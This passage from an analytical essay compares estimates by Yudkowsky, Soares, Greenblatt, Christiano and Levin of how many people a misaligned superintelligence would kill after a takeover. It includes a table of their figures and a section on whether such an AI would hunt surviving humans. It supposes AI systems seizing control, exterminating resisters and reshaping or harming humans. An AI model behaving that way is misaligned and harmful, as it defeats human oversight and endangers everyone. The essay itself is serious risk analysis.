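In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight that he and Soares make with the forty-one stones. He compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and says that Arnault won't send you $77 just because you ask.

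Yudkowsky says this argument is about AIs that don't care about humans, so it doesn't contradict Greenblatt, who thinks AIs probably will care a little. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent his fortune on random things costing $77 each, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. But humans are not a random item to an AI that learned from human writing, so it would be much more likely to spend resources on them than on a random item.

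Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your money on it. If peaches are worth $5 to you and apples five cents, and they cost the same, you will buy only peaches. Similarly, if preserving the Earth meant giving up one galaxy, an AI that liked the Earth a little and galaxies a lot would choose the galaxy.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means the kind that grows with wealth. He thinks this preference is natural because people have it. Even people who care mostly about the total amount of good in the universe probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would spare nobody. The commenter doubts that training produces the kind of preference Greenblatt describes. That is an empirical question, but nobody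 can test it yet on an AI that controls galaxies.

Soares worries instead that the AI might preserve something that only resembles humans. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces them with an improved copy. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he says he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship.

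The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly suggests that people who love nature would change the parasites that cause animals agony if they could. It also describes an AI that grants people's wishes without safeguards, so humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for it.

Christiano answers that kindness usually includes respect for what others want. If people found that the creatures they were trying to help hated the help as much as being murdered, most would try something else. Another commenter asked why anyone unsure how to help aliens wouldn't leave them alone. Leaving them alone would work for aliens on their own planet, but it wouldn't save survivors on a planet the AI was about to overheat. The AI would have to intervene to keep them alive, and the more it intervened, the more opportunities it would have to change them.

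A small preference could also be cruel. One commenter asked why an AI that had picked up a trace of human kindness wouldn't also pick up the human enjoyment of power or of an enemy's suffering, and thought that dying might be better than living under such an AI. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, and was only denying that it would be completely indifferent. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to predict that an AI will kill people merely because this is the easiest way to avoid future conflict.

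### Levin's and Christiano's numbers

John-Clark Levin expects far more deaths than Greenblatt does. He gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny number survive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die.

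Levin's 29% and Greenblatt's 25% aren't directly comparable, because only Greenblatt's figure assumes that a takeover has happened. If Levin's takeovers are roughly the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die, then about 78% of them end in extinction or a human zoo. Levin doesn't give that number, and it includes cases with a few survivors, which Greenblatt would not count as extinction.

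Levin expects the death toll to be near one extreme or the other, partly by analogy with airliner accidents. He says about half of fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and only a few kill around half the passengers. The analogy is poor for an AI that hunts people, since survivors would live in thousands of places and a search could find some and miss others. It is much better for heat and darkness, which would reach everyone.

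In 2023 Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Given only this estimate, the chance of extinction could be almost anything up to 50%, because a disaster that kills four billion people leaves about as many alive. We also can't infer much about the average number of deaths without knowing how many people die in the worst cases and in the milder ones.

In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, however, he said 50% was a much more reasonable best guess than 95% for the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone. If he meant both estimates literally, nearly every takeover that kills billions of people would go on to kill everyone. But he was discussing how to simplify a public message, so he may have meant "everyone" loosely.

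He has since become more worried about a takeover happening soon. In Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term and warns that "most people could die." The article gives no new figure for deaths after a takeover, so his 50% estimate may be out of date.

| Whose guess | What it measures | What it assumes | Figure |
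|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Chance that everyone dies within 300 years | A takeover | 25% |
| Greenblatt | Average share of people who die | A takeover | 50% |
| Levin | Chance that everyone dies or a tiny number live in zoo-like conditions | No assumption that a takeover happens | 29% |
| Levin | Average share of people who die | A takeover | 89% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Chance that billions of people die | A takeover | 50% |
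| Christiano, 2023 | Chance that everyone dies, perhaps meant loosely | A misaligned AI | 50% |

The most comparable figures in the table are Greenblatt's 50% and Levin's 89%, which are both estimates of the average share of people who die after a takeover. Even these are personal guesses, and Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity.

### How much the threat from survivors adds

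Hunting can add to the chance of extinction only if some people would otherwise have lived. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI hunts down and kills everyone who survives its expansion. Hunting then adds only 2.5 percentage points to the chance of extinction if expansion alone has a 95% chance of killing everyone, but 42.5 points if that chance is 15%, as Greenblatt thinks.

Soares and Yudkowsky are close to the first case. They think that an AI is very unlikely to care about people in the right way, and that an AI that doesn't care will use up whatever people need to live. So on Soares's own view, his argument that people might build a second superintelligence adds almost nothing to the chance of extinction and mainly affects how soon people die.

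Greenblatt thinks people would probably survive expansion, so hunting could matter much more. But he doesn't think an AI would often kill everyone to take or keep power. He estimates that all such killing adds about 4 percentage points, and hunting the last survivors accounts for an unknown part of that.

The threat matters most on Levin's view, because he expects the AI to exterminate people who fight back. Such killing could account for most of his estimate, although he doesn't divide it up. Some of the estimate comes from AIs that change the climate, or that irrationally kill people even though this greatly harms the AIs' own interests. But the threat gives much less reason to expect an AI to pursue a few farmers after the fighting is over.

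Christiano takes fear of humans seriously only as a motive for a weak AI, and he doesn't say how much of his 50% estimate comes from it. Such an AI would also take the longest to overheat the planet or cover the sun. Until then, survivors in remote places would be fairly safe from its industry, and whether they lived could depend on whether it feared them.
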